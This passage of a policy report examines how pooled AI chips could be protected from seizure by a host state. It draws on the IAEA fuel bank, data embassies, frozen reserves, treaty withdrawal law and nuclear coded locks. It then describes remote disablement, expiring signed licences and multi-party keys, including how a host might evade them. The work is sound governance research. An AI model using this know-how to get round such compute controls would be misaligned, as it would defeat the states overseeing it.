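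Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA also needed permission from neighbouring countries to move the uranium. Russia signed a transit agreement in 2015. China signed one in April 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese transit assured for LEU Bank* (2017). The French cylinders took more than four weeks to arrive by lorry, ship and train via Russia. If Russia and China both closed their borders, the IAEA would still own the uranium but would struggle to get it out.

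Chips are easier to transport. Servers holding 100,000 H100s weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes. About a dozen large cargo planes could carry them, but the owner would still need the host to open its airports.

### What the agreement contains

The Kazakh agreement gives the IAEA legal ownership and control of the uranium (Republic of Kazakhstan, *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic*, 2016). The uranium bank otherwise remains subject to Kazakh law and courts, so Kazakhstan kept sovereignty over the site.

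Most pooled AI chips would initially have weaker legal protection than the IAEA has in Kazakhstan, because they would still belong to private companies, often ones from the host country. An international body would have to buy or lease the chips before it could get the same protection.

The agreement protects the IAEA's property from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation, whether the order comes from the government, a court or parliament. The IAEA can waive its immunity from a lawsuit, but the waiver does not extend to enforcement, so someone who sued the agency and won could not take the uranium as payment.

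Kazakh officials may not go near the uranium without the consent of the IAEA's director general, except for safety inspections, the operator's normal work and emergencies. The operator must record each of these visits and report it to the IAEA. The same exceptions would be much riskier at a running data centre, where technicians handle the machines every day to replace parts. An AI agreement could let firefighters in but require inspectors to be present whenever anyone changes the software or the network.

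Kazakhstan must let IAEA staff enter and leave the country, issue their visas quickly and free of charge, and not expel them for doing their work. Staff who are not Kazakh citizens are also immune from arrest. Powerful hosts sometimes break such promises. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, a visa to address the United Nations in New York, despite its agreement with the organisation. The General Assembly moved the debate to Geneva.

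Free movement of goods matters because it includes the right to remove the stock. Kazakhstan may not ban the IAEA's imports or exports, but the agency must send it a list of the property at least 90 days before moving any. That rule is reasonable for customs paperwork on uranium, but with AI chips it would give the host three months' warning of a removal. A well-prepared host might need only three to seven weeks to take over a large cluster and train a 10^26 FLOP model on it. An AI agreement should therefore let the owner switch the chips off immediately and ship them out when it can.

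The host must also protect the site. Kazakhstan has to keep intruders out and ensure that a licensed operator is always available, even if the Ulba plant closes or fails to do its job. The IAEA can fit its own locks and seals and install equipment to check that the uranium is safe from theft, sabotage and forcible seizure. Any such arrangement is vulnerable because the police who keep intruders out are also best placed to carry out a seizure.

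Kazakhstan charges the IAEA one euro a year for storage. If a Kazakh breach ends the agreement and the bank has to leave the country, Kazakhstan pays for the move. If the agreement expires, the IAEA pays. This division of costs is sensible, but the price of moving cylinders, or even a data centre, would not deter a government that wanted superintelligence.

Each side in a dispute appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If one side fails to appoint its arbitrator within six months, the president of the International Court of Justice can do so, and the two arbitrators then have another six months to agree on the third. An uncooperative host could therefore delay the start of the case by about a year. An AI agreement would need judges who are already appointed and could issue an order within days.

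The agreement lasts ten years and renews automatically unless one side gives at least a year's notice. The first term ends in January 2027. During a term, it can end only by mutual consent or a year after one side gives notice that the other has seriously breached it, so Kazakhstan has no right to leave mid-term over a change in its policy.

A host could also try to escape its obligations by leaving the organisation. The IAEA's general agreement on privileges and immunities binds a state only while it is a member of the agency. Zoryana Vovchok, an IAEA official writing in Yudin's volume, therefore advised that the host agreement should refer to those privileges, so that they would survive the host's departure. The host of a pooled AI facility should likewise sign a separate treaty that keeps the site immune even if the host leaves the main agreement.

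The fuel bank is only weak evidence that such clauses restrain a host, because Kazakhstan has little to gain by breaking them. The uranium is too weakly enriched for a bomb, and Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant of its own. The donors' $150 million is also small next to the price of 100,000 H100s, which was about $3 billion in 2025. Kazakhstan may face a harder test later. In May 2026 it signalled that it would take Iran's stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium if Washington and Tehran reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026).

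### The Russian reserve at Angarsk

Russia keeps a similar reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia, but it owns the uranium itself. The IAEA inspects the store and decides which countries may buy from it. When the director general requests a delivery, Russia must issue the export licences and bring the uranium to the port of St Petersburg, where ownership passes to the IAEA and then almost immediately to the buyer.

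The arrangement usefully spares the director general from needing the approval of the IAEA's board for each delivery, since the board might include the governments that had cut off the buyer. But if Russia refused to deliver, the IAEA would have no uranium of its own to reclaim and no tribunal to turn to. The agreement provides only for consultations, and either side can end it at any time with a year's notice.

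Russia also set up a company at Angarsk to sell uranium enrichment to other countries, and kept a controlling share. Ukraine took a 10% stake in 2010, which guaranteed it a quota of enrichment, but the plant was in Russia, which annexed Crimea less than four years later.

For the United States and China, an AI agreement would probably look more like Angarsk than Kazakhstan. Each government would promise not to seize its own companies' chips on its own territory. Inspectors could check whether it kept the promise, but no outsider would own the chips. U.S. courts also apply a later act of Congress even if it conflicts with an earlier treaty, so an American seizure could be legal at home while breaking international law.

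### The Bank for International Settlements

The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which holds deposits for central banks, has had stronger protection since 1930. Its charter exempts its property and deposits from seizure, confiscation and similar measures, in peace and in war. Switzerland promised six other governments that it would give the charter the force of law and not change it without their consent. If Switzerland breaks this promise, those governments have a legal right to object, whereas the fuel bank's agreement has only two parties.

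In 2010 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the immunity and stopped creditors of Argentina from seizing reserves that the country's central bank had deposited in Basel.

The legal immunity from seizure held by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel did not protect deposits against an order from the depositor. After German troops occupied Prague in March 1939, the Germans forced the directors of the Czechoslovak central bank to request the transfer of about 23 tonnes of gold to Germany's Reichsbank. The gold was in London, in the BIS's account at the Bank of England. The BIS and the Bank of England carried out the order because it came from the proper officials.

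An invader or a coup leader could gain control of pooled chips by forcing the owner's managers to hand over access. A custody agreement could guard against this by requiring all parties to freeze the chips if the owner's government falls or an army occupies its capital.

### Data embassies

Governments have recently begun to give data centres similar protection. A data embassy stores one state's data in another state while the first state keeps legal control of it. Estonia, which runs most of its public services online, signed an agreement for one with Luxembourg in June 2017 to keep a safe copy of its records abroad. Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés, published the text in *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017).

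Luxembourg may not search or requisition the rooms that hold Estonia's equipment, and its officials may enter them only with Estonia's approval or in an emergency such as a fire. The equipment is immune from every form of legal process. Luxembourg must protect the rooms as well as it protects its own. According to the explanatory notes, the site is not legally an embassy and its staff have no immunity. A similar agreement for pooled AI compute would have to add protection for inspectors and engineers.

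Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg was in use by June 2019. Patrick Houtsch, head of Luxembourg's government computing centre, told Euronews (2019) that Estonia would not have had the same guarantees from a commercial cloud provider. A second country, Monaco, opened a data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

| | Kazakh fuel bank | Angarsk reserve | Estonian data embassy |
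|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the stock | IAEA | Russia, until delivery | Estonia |
| Who provides the building | Kazakhstan | Russia | Luxembourg |
| Entry by host officials | With consent, for safety inspections or in emergencies | Russia's own site, under IAEA inspection | With consent or in emergencies |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Consultations only | Arbitration |
| Early exit by the host | Only by mutual consent or after a serious breach by the IAEA | Any time, with one year's notice | Any time, with two years' notice |

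Other states have tried to offer this protection through domestic law. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that applies foreign customers' home law to data they store in Bahrain. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would create three types of hub to host foreign data and computer systems, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). Political analysts and industry insiders told Computer Weekly that embassy status for foreign computers could help Saudi Arabia obtain advanced American AI chips, which export controls then restricted. The draft has not become law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

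A host can repeal immunity granted under its own domestic law. Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg is protected by a treaty, but it is a limited precedent for AI chips. Luxembourg has little use for Estonian land registers, and Estonia can encrypt its data so that no one who seizes it can read it. AI chips are valuable to anyone who can run them, even without access to the owner's data.

### Custodians that withheld what they held

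None of these agreements has been tested by a host determined to break it. Disputes over gold and currency reserves are better evidence of how custodians behave under political pressure, although central banks usually rely on contracts and general rules of state immunity rather than a special treaty.

The Bank of England holds about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold, worth almost $2 billion in 2020. In late 2018 President Nicolás Maduro's government tried to withdraw some of it, but the bank did not release it. In early 2019 Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president. He appointed a rival board for Venezuela's central bank, so the Bank of England was now receiving instructions about the same gold from two boards.

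In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British courts had to accept the British government's recognition of Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's president. In 2022 the High Court refused to give effect to Venezuelan judgments against Guaidó's board. But Venezuela's opposition dissolved its interim government soon afterwards, and Venezuela's gold was still in London in January 2026, when American forces captured Maduro.

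Britain kept Venezuela from its gold for years by deciding who could represent the country, without ever claiming to own the gold. The host of pooled chips could do the same after a disputed election or a coup. The Estonian agreement covers part of this problem. If Luxembourg cannot identify Estonia's representative when the agreement ends, it must protect the equipment as it would its own archives and hand it only to a lawful representative. An AI agreement should also bar anyone from using the chips in the meantime and name a body to decide who the lawful representative is.

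The Russian case is much larger. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. About €210 billion of this was in the European Union, mostly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. The EU left ownership with Russia, but since 2024 it has used Euroclear's windfall profits on the frozen cash to support Ukraine.

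In December 2025 the EU made its freeze on Russia's central bank reserves open-ended, so it no longer needed a unanimous vote every six months. Later that month, EU leaders considered lending Ukraine money backed by the frozen reserves. Belgium objected that it might have to repay Russia if a court ruled against the plan, and the leaders agreed that the EU would borrow €90 billion instead. Russia's central bank had already sued Euroclear in Moscow for about $230 billion.

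Nearly four years into a major war, fear of legal liability was still helping to keep European governments from confiscating Russia's reserves. But legal protection did not give Russia access to the reserves or stop the EU from using the profits on them. A host could treat AI chips in a similar way, leaving their ownership unchanged but announcing that it would run them for as long as an emergency lasted. An agreement that bans only confiscation would leave room for this, so it has to ban unauthorised use as well.

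### Legal grounds for leaving

A host that wants the chips may claim that its treaty obligations have ended. The main rules on when such obligations end are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

The simplest ground for leaving a treaty is a withdrawal clause. If a treaty has none, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that an AI agreement allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, and is meant to let parties keep ahead of an outsider that is building one. Most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites have longer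 notice periods.

Four months' notice would be too short for a state that hosts a pooled facility if it could keep using the chips during that time. A longer notice period would help little, because the host might still keep the chips afterward. The treaty should instead require the host to switch off the chips on the day it gives notice and let their owners remove them.

Under Article 60, a party can suspend or terminate a two-party treaty if the other side commits a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. The rules for larger treaties are stricter, but a state especially affected by a breach can suspend its obligations towards the offender. A host might accuse a rival of hiding chips and claim the right to stop complying. Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules for breaches, so the parties could agree that the duty to leave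 pooled chips alone continues even if another party cheats.

Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must affect an essential basis of their consent and radically alter the obligations they still have to perform. Finke thinks a likely case is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. The drafters could weaken this excuse by naming that danger in the treaty and setting out how the parties should respond, because a host could then hardly call it unforeseen.

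Necessity is a separate defence in customary law. A state can plead it only if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and if the breach does not seriously damage an essential interest of the states it owes the obligation to. To justify a seizure, a host might argue that a rival was about to build superintelligence. A treaty can rule out the defence, and an AI agreement should do so.

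Courts interpret these grounds narrowly. Hungary stopped work on a dam project with Czechoslovakia in 1989 and declared their treaty terminated in 1992, on grounds including necessity, changed circumstances and breaches by Czechoslovakia. The International Court of Justice rejected its case for termination five years later, in 1997.

A host state may ignore even a quick court ruling. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages, and Iran's government soon backed them. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages about two weeks after the United States applied to it, but Iran held most of them for another 13 months. The United States had frozen about $12 billion of Iranian assets, and releasing those assets became part of the settlement that freed the hostages.

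### Agreeing on the response in advance

A treaty cannot physically stop soldiers, but a well-drafted one can save other governments time by listing the acts that count as a seizure, such as expelling inspectors, cutting off their cameras or running an unapproved program. The list should also include nationalisation. When one of these acts occurs, the other governments can move straight to deciding what to do.

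A clear rule on ownership also makes it easier to disable the chips. If an international body owns them, it can switch off its own property without the host's permission at the time. If a local company owns them, the host can consent in the treaty to having them disabled after a seizure. Without such a clause, the host could call disabling them sabotage.

The treaty can also authorise sanctions. Under customary law, a state must normally ask the offender to comply and offer to negotiate before retaliating by suspending its own obligations, and the retaliation must be proportionate. It can still take urgent steps to protect its rights. An AI agreement could require members to freeze the host's assets and stop chip exports to it on the first day of a seizure, without another vote. Each host could also keep a large deposit abroad that it would automatically forfeit after a seizure. The parties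 would then avoid a long argument like Europe's over whether they could lawfully use the money.

These penalties would worry a small host more than the United States or China, which could retaliate against anyone who imposed them. If either government believed that the chips would give it superintelligence within weeks, it might also expect never to face the penalties. For these two hosts, the most useful clause is probably one in which the host consents to the chips being disabled, provided that someone outside its control can disable them.

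## Nuclear weapons on allied soil: coded locks and shared control

The United States has kept nuclear weapons in allied countries since the 1950s, so it has long had to consider what would happen if a host seized them. Around 1960, members of Congress and weapons scientists concluded that some allies could do so quite easily. The main technical response was the permissive action link, a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon so that no one can use the weapon without a code held elsewhere. American guards and the alliance itself also protect the weapons, so it is hard to tell how much the lock adds.

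### Weapons in Europe and "token custody"

In December 1957 NATO's leaders agreed to stock nuclear weapons in Europe for allied forces, under American control, to defend against the much larger Soviet army. Washington then negotiated an agreement with each host. The State Department noted in February 1961 that these agreements made the United States responsible for custody of the weapons but did not explain how custody would work. The West German and Italian governments did not ask when or how anyone might use the weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*.

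American law required the United States to keep possession of the weapons in peacetime, but allied air forces kept some aircraft on alert with American bombs already loaded. In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, visited 15 weapon sites in eight countries with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At a German airfield they found a loaded plane with a German pilot in the cockpit and a single 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. The sentry said that if the pilot tried to leave without permission, he would shoot him. Agnew told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead, according to an account quoted by Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, in a history of the locks.

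Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, called the arrangement "token custody" in the committee's *Executive Session* (1962). He feared espionage, sabotage and a seizure of the weapons, perhaps in a "Colonel's Revolt". France worried him most. President Charles de Gaulle had just survived an assassination attempt, and Holifield thought de Gaulle's death would leave the country in chaos, with no way to predict who might take power.

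The Joint Chiefs of Staff had assured other officials that American custodians could destroy the weapons if an enemy was about to capture them. John Pender, a State Department lawyer, pointed out in the department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961) that the chiefs had given no such assurance about a seizure by allied troops.

President Kennedy's administration paused new shipments of warheads for allied forces in January 1961, when about 500 were in Europe. At a *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told the committee that shipments would resume before the coded locks were ready and would bring the total to about 1,580 by July. The United States had sold its allies the aircraft and missiles and felt obliged to supply warheads for them. Gilpatric conceded that this was "putting the cart before the horse". An AI agreement could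 repeat the mistake if it moved chips into a pooled facility before engineers had built the promised safeguards.

### How permissive action links work

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those for American forces. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, had set out five options in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Kennedy chose the broadest, which Wiesner expected to take until August 1964.

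Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, from easiest to hardest. It could stop a single deranged person from firing a weapon, or satisfy the legal and political demands for American control. It could also keep American and allied troops from using weapons without permission during a crisis or war. The hardest aim was to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner wrote that this last aim "cannot be fully achieved" until the laboratories found a way to make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy therefore approved the first locks knowing they might not stop a determined host.

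In a design from 1961, a decoder deep inside the weapon interrupts the circuits that arm it. A cable connects the decoder to a socket near the surface, where an operator enters the code, and the right code completes the circuits. Someone without the code would have to take the weapon apart to reach the circuits. For bombs that engineers could not quickly refit, Wiesner proposed a combination lock over the socket for a plug needed to arm the bomb.

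Later locks had longer codes and more functions, according to Bellovin's history and an official list, *Contemporary Electro-Mechanical Control Systems*.

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | In some versions, two people each held half the combination |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads |
| Category B | 4 digits | Pilot could unlock the bomb from the cockpit; later models limited wrong attempts |
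| Category C | 6 digits | Too many wrong codes disabled the bomb |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several codes, including some for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to Category D, with a longer code |

A limit on attempts protects a weapon more than a longer code does. At one attempt every ten seconds, a thief could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. If the weapon disabled itself after ten wrong codes, the thief would have one chance in 1,000 of guessing correctly, or one in 100,000 with a six-digit code.

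The newer locks also respond to tampering. Bellovin quotes a 1987 book by Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, who reported that any attempt to bypass such a lock would disable the weapon until the factory rebuilt it. They wrote that even a thief who had the drawings and a national laboratory's skills was thought unable to set it off without the code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) is more modest, describing the locks as a way to "delay" deliberate unauthorised use.

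Coded locks don't stop a thief from removing a bomb's plutonium or enriched uranium. A state with weapons designers and enough time could dismantle the bomb and build a new one from the material. Bellovin mentions an unconfirmed report that some weapons can deform their plutonium core with an explosion. Having to machine the core again would delay a thief but not prevent them from reusing the plutonium.

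Pender recognised this limit in 1961. He distinguished custody (physically guarding a weapon) from control (preventing its unauthorised use). A lock gives the owner control but cannot stop a seizure. Pender still thought it would "probably remove the primary motive for seizure", because the ally would gain a weapon it could not fire. The same reasoning is the best argument for putting locks on AI chips.

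The military was wary of the locks. General Lyman Lemnitzer, soon to become NATO's supreme commander, told Holifield's committee that American forces might be unable to use their weapons if an attack destroyed a headquarters or cut communications. Wiesner answered that the American custodian at the site could hold the code if circumstances required it. That would keep the weapon usable, but a host that captured the custodian might also get the code.

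### The lock, the guards and the alliance

Under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, the United States stores nuclear bombs in allied countries, and some allies train their own pilots to deliver them in a war. In *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 100 American tactical bombs are at European bases. China Military Online's *NATO may accelerate forward deployment of nuclear forces* (2026), a critical commentary, gives the same number and places them at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) count Türkiye only as a host, and the other four among the countries that operate nuclear forces in Europe.

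NATO is planning for more nuclear weapons in Europe, according to Kurier's *Abschreckung gegen Russland* (2026). n-tv's *Rutte* (2026) says American bombs may already be at Lakenheath, an air base in England.

The bombs lie in vaults under the floors of hardened aircraft shelters. American troops have custody of them, while host forces protect the wider base. The custodians hand over a bomb for an allied plane to carry only after NATO commanders have authorised the allied unit and American commanders have separately authorised the custodians.

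The coded lock works even when the weapon is unguarded, but only until a thief finds a way round it. The guards can refuse to hand over the bomb, disable it and raise the alarm. They are too few to hold a base against the host's army, and outer security at these bases has sometimes been poor. In 2010 Belgian peace activists got inside the Kleine Brogel air base, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Bombspotting*, though a military spokesperson said the shelters they reached held no nuclear weapons. The guards protect against a host government mainly because it would have to attack American soldiers to get past them. Civilian inspectors at a data centre would give much weaker protection.

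The alliance discourages hosts from trying to seize the weapons. NATO's host countries rely on the United States for their defence and already have a say in nuclear planning, so they have little to gain from a stolen bomb and a great deal to lose. No host is known to have seized one. The alliance is probably the main reason, because hosts left the weapons alone even in the years when they had no locks and few guards. An AI agreement between rivals would lack this protection, so it would have to rely much more on locks and guards.

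### Two keys for Thor and Jupiter

The United States and its allies instead shared control of two early missiles, the Thor and the Jupiter. Britain hosted 60 Thors from 1959 to 1963, and Royal Air Force crews operated them. A British officer needed one key to launch a Thor, and an American officer needed another to arm its warhead, so neither government could fire it alone. Italy hosted 30 Jupiters and Turkey hosted 15.

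Two keys protect both the host and the owner, whereas a permissive action link mainly protects the owner. The two keys assured Britain that the United States would not start a nuclear war from the Thor sites without British consent. But because both keys were at the site, a host that decided to seize a missile could have taken the second key from the American officer at gunpoint, or tried to rewire the controls. With a permissive action link, the host could not have forced the code out of an officer who didn't know it.

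Kennedy gave the Jupiters top priority for coded locks, but those in Turkey still had none during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. According to Bellovin, Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs order the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. The United States removed them the following spring.

A two-key system would suit a data centre where both the host and the outside parties wanted a veto over dangerous work. It would do little against a seizure if the outside parties kept their key in the building.

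### Algeria, Cyprus and Incirlik

On the night of 21 April 1961, French generals who opposed Algerian independence revolted and seized Algiers. France had a nuclear device ready for testing at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara. The French exploded it on 25 April, as the revolt was collapsing, and the yield was much smaller than planned. According to an account quoted by Bellovin, which misdates the revolt to 1960, the government ordered the test to keep the device from the rebels, but historians still disagree about the motive.

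If the account is right, the French government kept the device from being seized by detonating it, and could do so only because the staff at the test site obeyed. An owner of AI chips could also destroy them to prevent a seizure, but would need either loyal people at the site or a way to destroy the chips remotely.

In July 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. Both countries hosted American nuclear weapons. Bellovin, citing a memoir by former US Air Force secretary Thomas Reed, describes an armed quarrel that year between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey. During the quarrel, the US defence secretary reportedly learned that many tactical weapons had no permissive action links (coded locks) and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted the weapons.

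American forces reportedly took the bombs off Greek and Turkish alert aircraft and put them into storage. They could do this because they still had custody, and neither host tried to stop them. The United States finished installing the locks two years later, 14 years after Kennedy's order. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had simple mechanical locks.

The third case was a coup attempt in Turkey on the night of 15 July 2016. The Incirlik air base then held an estimated 50 American nuclear bombs, and tanker aircraft from the base refuelled the rebels' jets. The Turkish government closed the airspace, cut the base's mains electricity for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander. American forces ran the base on generators. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to take the bombs, and some are still there.

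Incirlik is the most worrying of these cases for a pooled facility, because a senior officer of the host state was accused of joining the plot from inside the base. The American custodians also depended on roads and power lines that they did not control. However, a government's power cut would do far more to stop rebels from using a data centre than from using stored bombs, because a cluster needs electricity to run.

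### How chips differ from bombs

About 100 bombs at six bases are few enough for American soldiers to guard closely, but a single pooled facility might hold 100,000 chips. The bombs also stay in their vaults for years, while chips in a working data centre run day and night and are maintained by local technicians. Any of those technicians might help the host, or learn enough about the locks to get round them.

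A stored bomb stays locked without any action by its owner, and whoever seizes it needs the code to use it. A working cluster is already unlocked, so the host can keep using it unless someone outside sends an order to stop or the chips need a permission that soon expires. The owner may therefore have to act quickly to protect a cluster.

Accidental lockouts would also be more disruptive with chips than with bombs. If a technical fault keeps a bomb locked for a week in peacetime, the public will not notice, but a data centre's customers would notice locked chips within minutes. Operators would press for exceptions and spare codes, each of which would help a host state that tried to seize the chips.

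Chips are easier to protect in one respect, though, because a single unlocked chip is almost harmless, while a single bomb with a failed lock could destroy a city. Suppose a host seized 100,000 H100s and could get only 10% of them to work. At best, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would then take almost four months instead of 12 days. A lock on chips could therefore fail fairly often and still be useful, as long as the failures were independent. If one trick unlocked every chip of the same design, the lock would delay the host only until it found that trick.

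A lock that only delays the use of a seized weapon is useful if someone will act during the delay. The United States has troops to recover a missing bomb and strong reasons to send them. If a lock on AI chips delayed a well-prepared host by a month, other states could use that month to organise sanctions or prepare an attack, but they could also waste it arguing about whether the seizure was a breach.

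Negotiators can also use the time, as they did with Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine had skilled missile engineers and might eventually have got round the controls. The United States and Russia instead persuaded it to give up the weapons in return for money, reactor fuel and security assurances, and the last warheads left in 1996. The negotiations worked partly because Ukraine could do very little with the warheads in the meantime.

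### When the host is a great power

The United States owns the nuclear bombs it keeps in other NATO countries, holds their codes and has thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a host that stole a few would still be far weaker. Most pooled AI chips, by contrast, would belong to companies from the great power that hosts them. If the United States were the host, a code held by an American company would not restrain the government, which could order the company to hand it over.

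Great powers have also been less willing to lock their own weapons at home. Holifield's committee wanted locks on the bombs in Europe but objected to putting them on weapons aboard American ships, because it feared the locks would delay the weapons' use. Bellovin writes that the unlock code at American missile silos was once set to eight zeros, though the Air Force has denied this. When a government holds both the weapons and the code, the lock gives some protection against rogue officers but does not restrain the government.

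The code would therefore have to be kept somewhere the host could not reach. In 1961 Pender thought an electronic lock might make it easier for several countries to share control of nuclear weapons. Early that year the State Department reviewed a congressional study that included the option of transferring the weapons to an independent NATO force. The United States never transferred them. It later shared the lock's design with other nuclear powers and offered it to the Soviet Union, which was not interested, but it kept the codes to its own weapons.

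A coded lock could restrain the American or Chinese government only if that government let foreigners hold a code required to run its own machines on its own soil. No nuclear power is known to have accepted this for its weapons. The United States and China might find it easier to accept for AI chips if each could also block the other's, since each would then get something in return.

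## Remote disablement and shared keys for AI chips

Remote disablement means making chips stop working from a distance. It could give foreign governments a lock on AI chips like the permissive action link on a nuclear weapon. In one design, the chips stop when someone outside the site sends an order. In the other, they stop unless outsiders regularly renew a permission. Neither design yet exists in a form that engineers would trust against a government that physically holds the chips.

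### Sending an order or withholding a permission

Remote disablement has worked against careless thieves. In 2022 Russian troops stole farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. When the machinery reached Chechnya, the thieves found that it had been locked remotely.

A government seizing a data centre could disconnect it from outside networks before sending in police, and a remote order to disable the chips would then never arrive. Training needs no outside connection, so the cluster would keep running.

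If the chips need regularly renewed permission to run, a seizer who cuts the network also cuts off the renewals. However, the chips keep running until their current permission expires, whereas a remote shutdown order takes effect within seconds. An agreement could use both, with the expiring permission as a backup in case the order fails. A seizer who physically holds the chips can weaken any lock over time, so even a good lock only delays the seizer.

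### How an expiring licence works

The permission is usually a licence with a digital signature. The signer creates the signature with a secret number called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. The chipmaker builds the public key into a secure element, a small protected circuit that controls whether the rest of the chip can run.

To renew the licence, the secure element generates a random number and sends it to the licensing body. The body signs a reply containing the same number and an allowance, such as a week of running time or a fixed amount of computation. The secure element checks the signature and the number. Because the number is different each time, an operator can't reuse an old licence.

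If the reply is valid, the secure element loads the allowance into a counter, which runs down as the chip works. The chip normally requests its next licence well before the counter reaches zero. If no licence arrives in time, the secure element cuts off circuits that the chip needs, and the chip stops.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews several versions of this idea. In one, by the researcher James Petrie, thousands of tiny security blocks each control a piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. In another, from the RAND Corporation, a chip without a valid licence slows to 1% of its normal speed. A seized cluster of 100,000 H100s would then run like a cluster of 1,000 and take about three years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

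The length of the licence limits how long a host could use seized chips. The host would probably seize the chips just after a renewal, so the other parties should assume that it can use the whole period. The table shows how much computing the host could do before the chips stopped, at the best-case speed of 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip.

| Licence length | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
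|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 7 days | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP |

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) give three months as an example of a licence renewal period in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. That would be far too long for a large pooled facility, since a host with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run more than seven times in three months. A one-week licence would stop the run at about 60%. With a million chips, the licence would have to be as short as about a day. Petrie and colleagues would let the signers change the period, so an agreement could start with long licences and shorten them as algorithms improve.

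Short licences make technical faults more disruptive. If a software error interrupted renewals for two days, a site with one-day licences would shut down. Renewing a seven-day licence every day would give engineers at least six days to fix the fault, but anyone who seized the site could also keep using the chips for at least six days.

Chips could instead fall back to a limited mode when their licence expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a permanent set of basic rules that would always allow small computations. A hospital could then keep using a modest model during a dispute. Aarne and Petrie expect these rules to be very difficult to build into early versions.

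Idle chips in storage are an easier case. They need no licence until someone has a lawful use for them, so a host that seized them would have no running time.

### Multi-party keys

If a single body signs every licence, the host has to bribe, threaten or rob only that body. A multi-party key is a permission that takes effect only if a set number of the key holders agree.

Suppose that states A, B, C, D and E each hold a key, and that the chips run only with a current licence signed by at least three of them. State A seizes the facility on its territory and signs a new licence, but it needs two more signatures. If its allies B and C also sign, the chips keep running, and D and E can't stop them. If only B signs, the chips stop when the current licence expires.

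| Signatures required out of five | Allies the host needs | Other states that must refuse to stop its chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nobody can stop them |
| 2 | 1 | All 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | Any 1 |

Requiring few signatures therefore lets the allies of a state that seizes chips keep them running. If many signatures are required, a single state can switch off everyone's chips, including those of states that have done nothing wrong. It might refuse to sign over a trade dispute, or be unable to sign because its government has collapsed.

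Separate licences for each site would limit the damage, because the key holders could refuse one facility and renew the rest. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a group controlling such a system might slow down one country's chips over a political disagreement, or to make that country share its technology. They therefore expect major powers to demand a veto.

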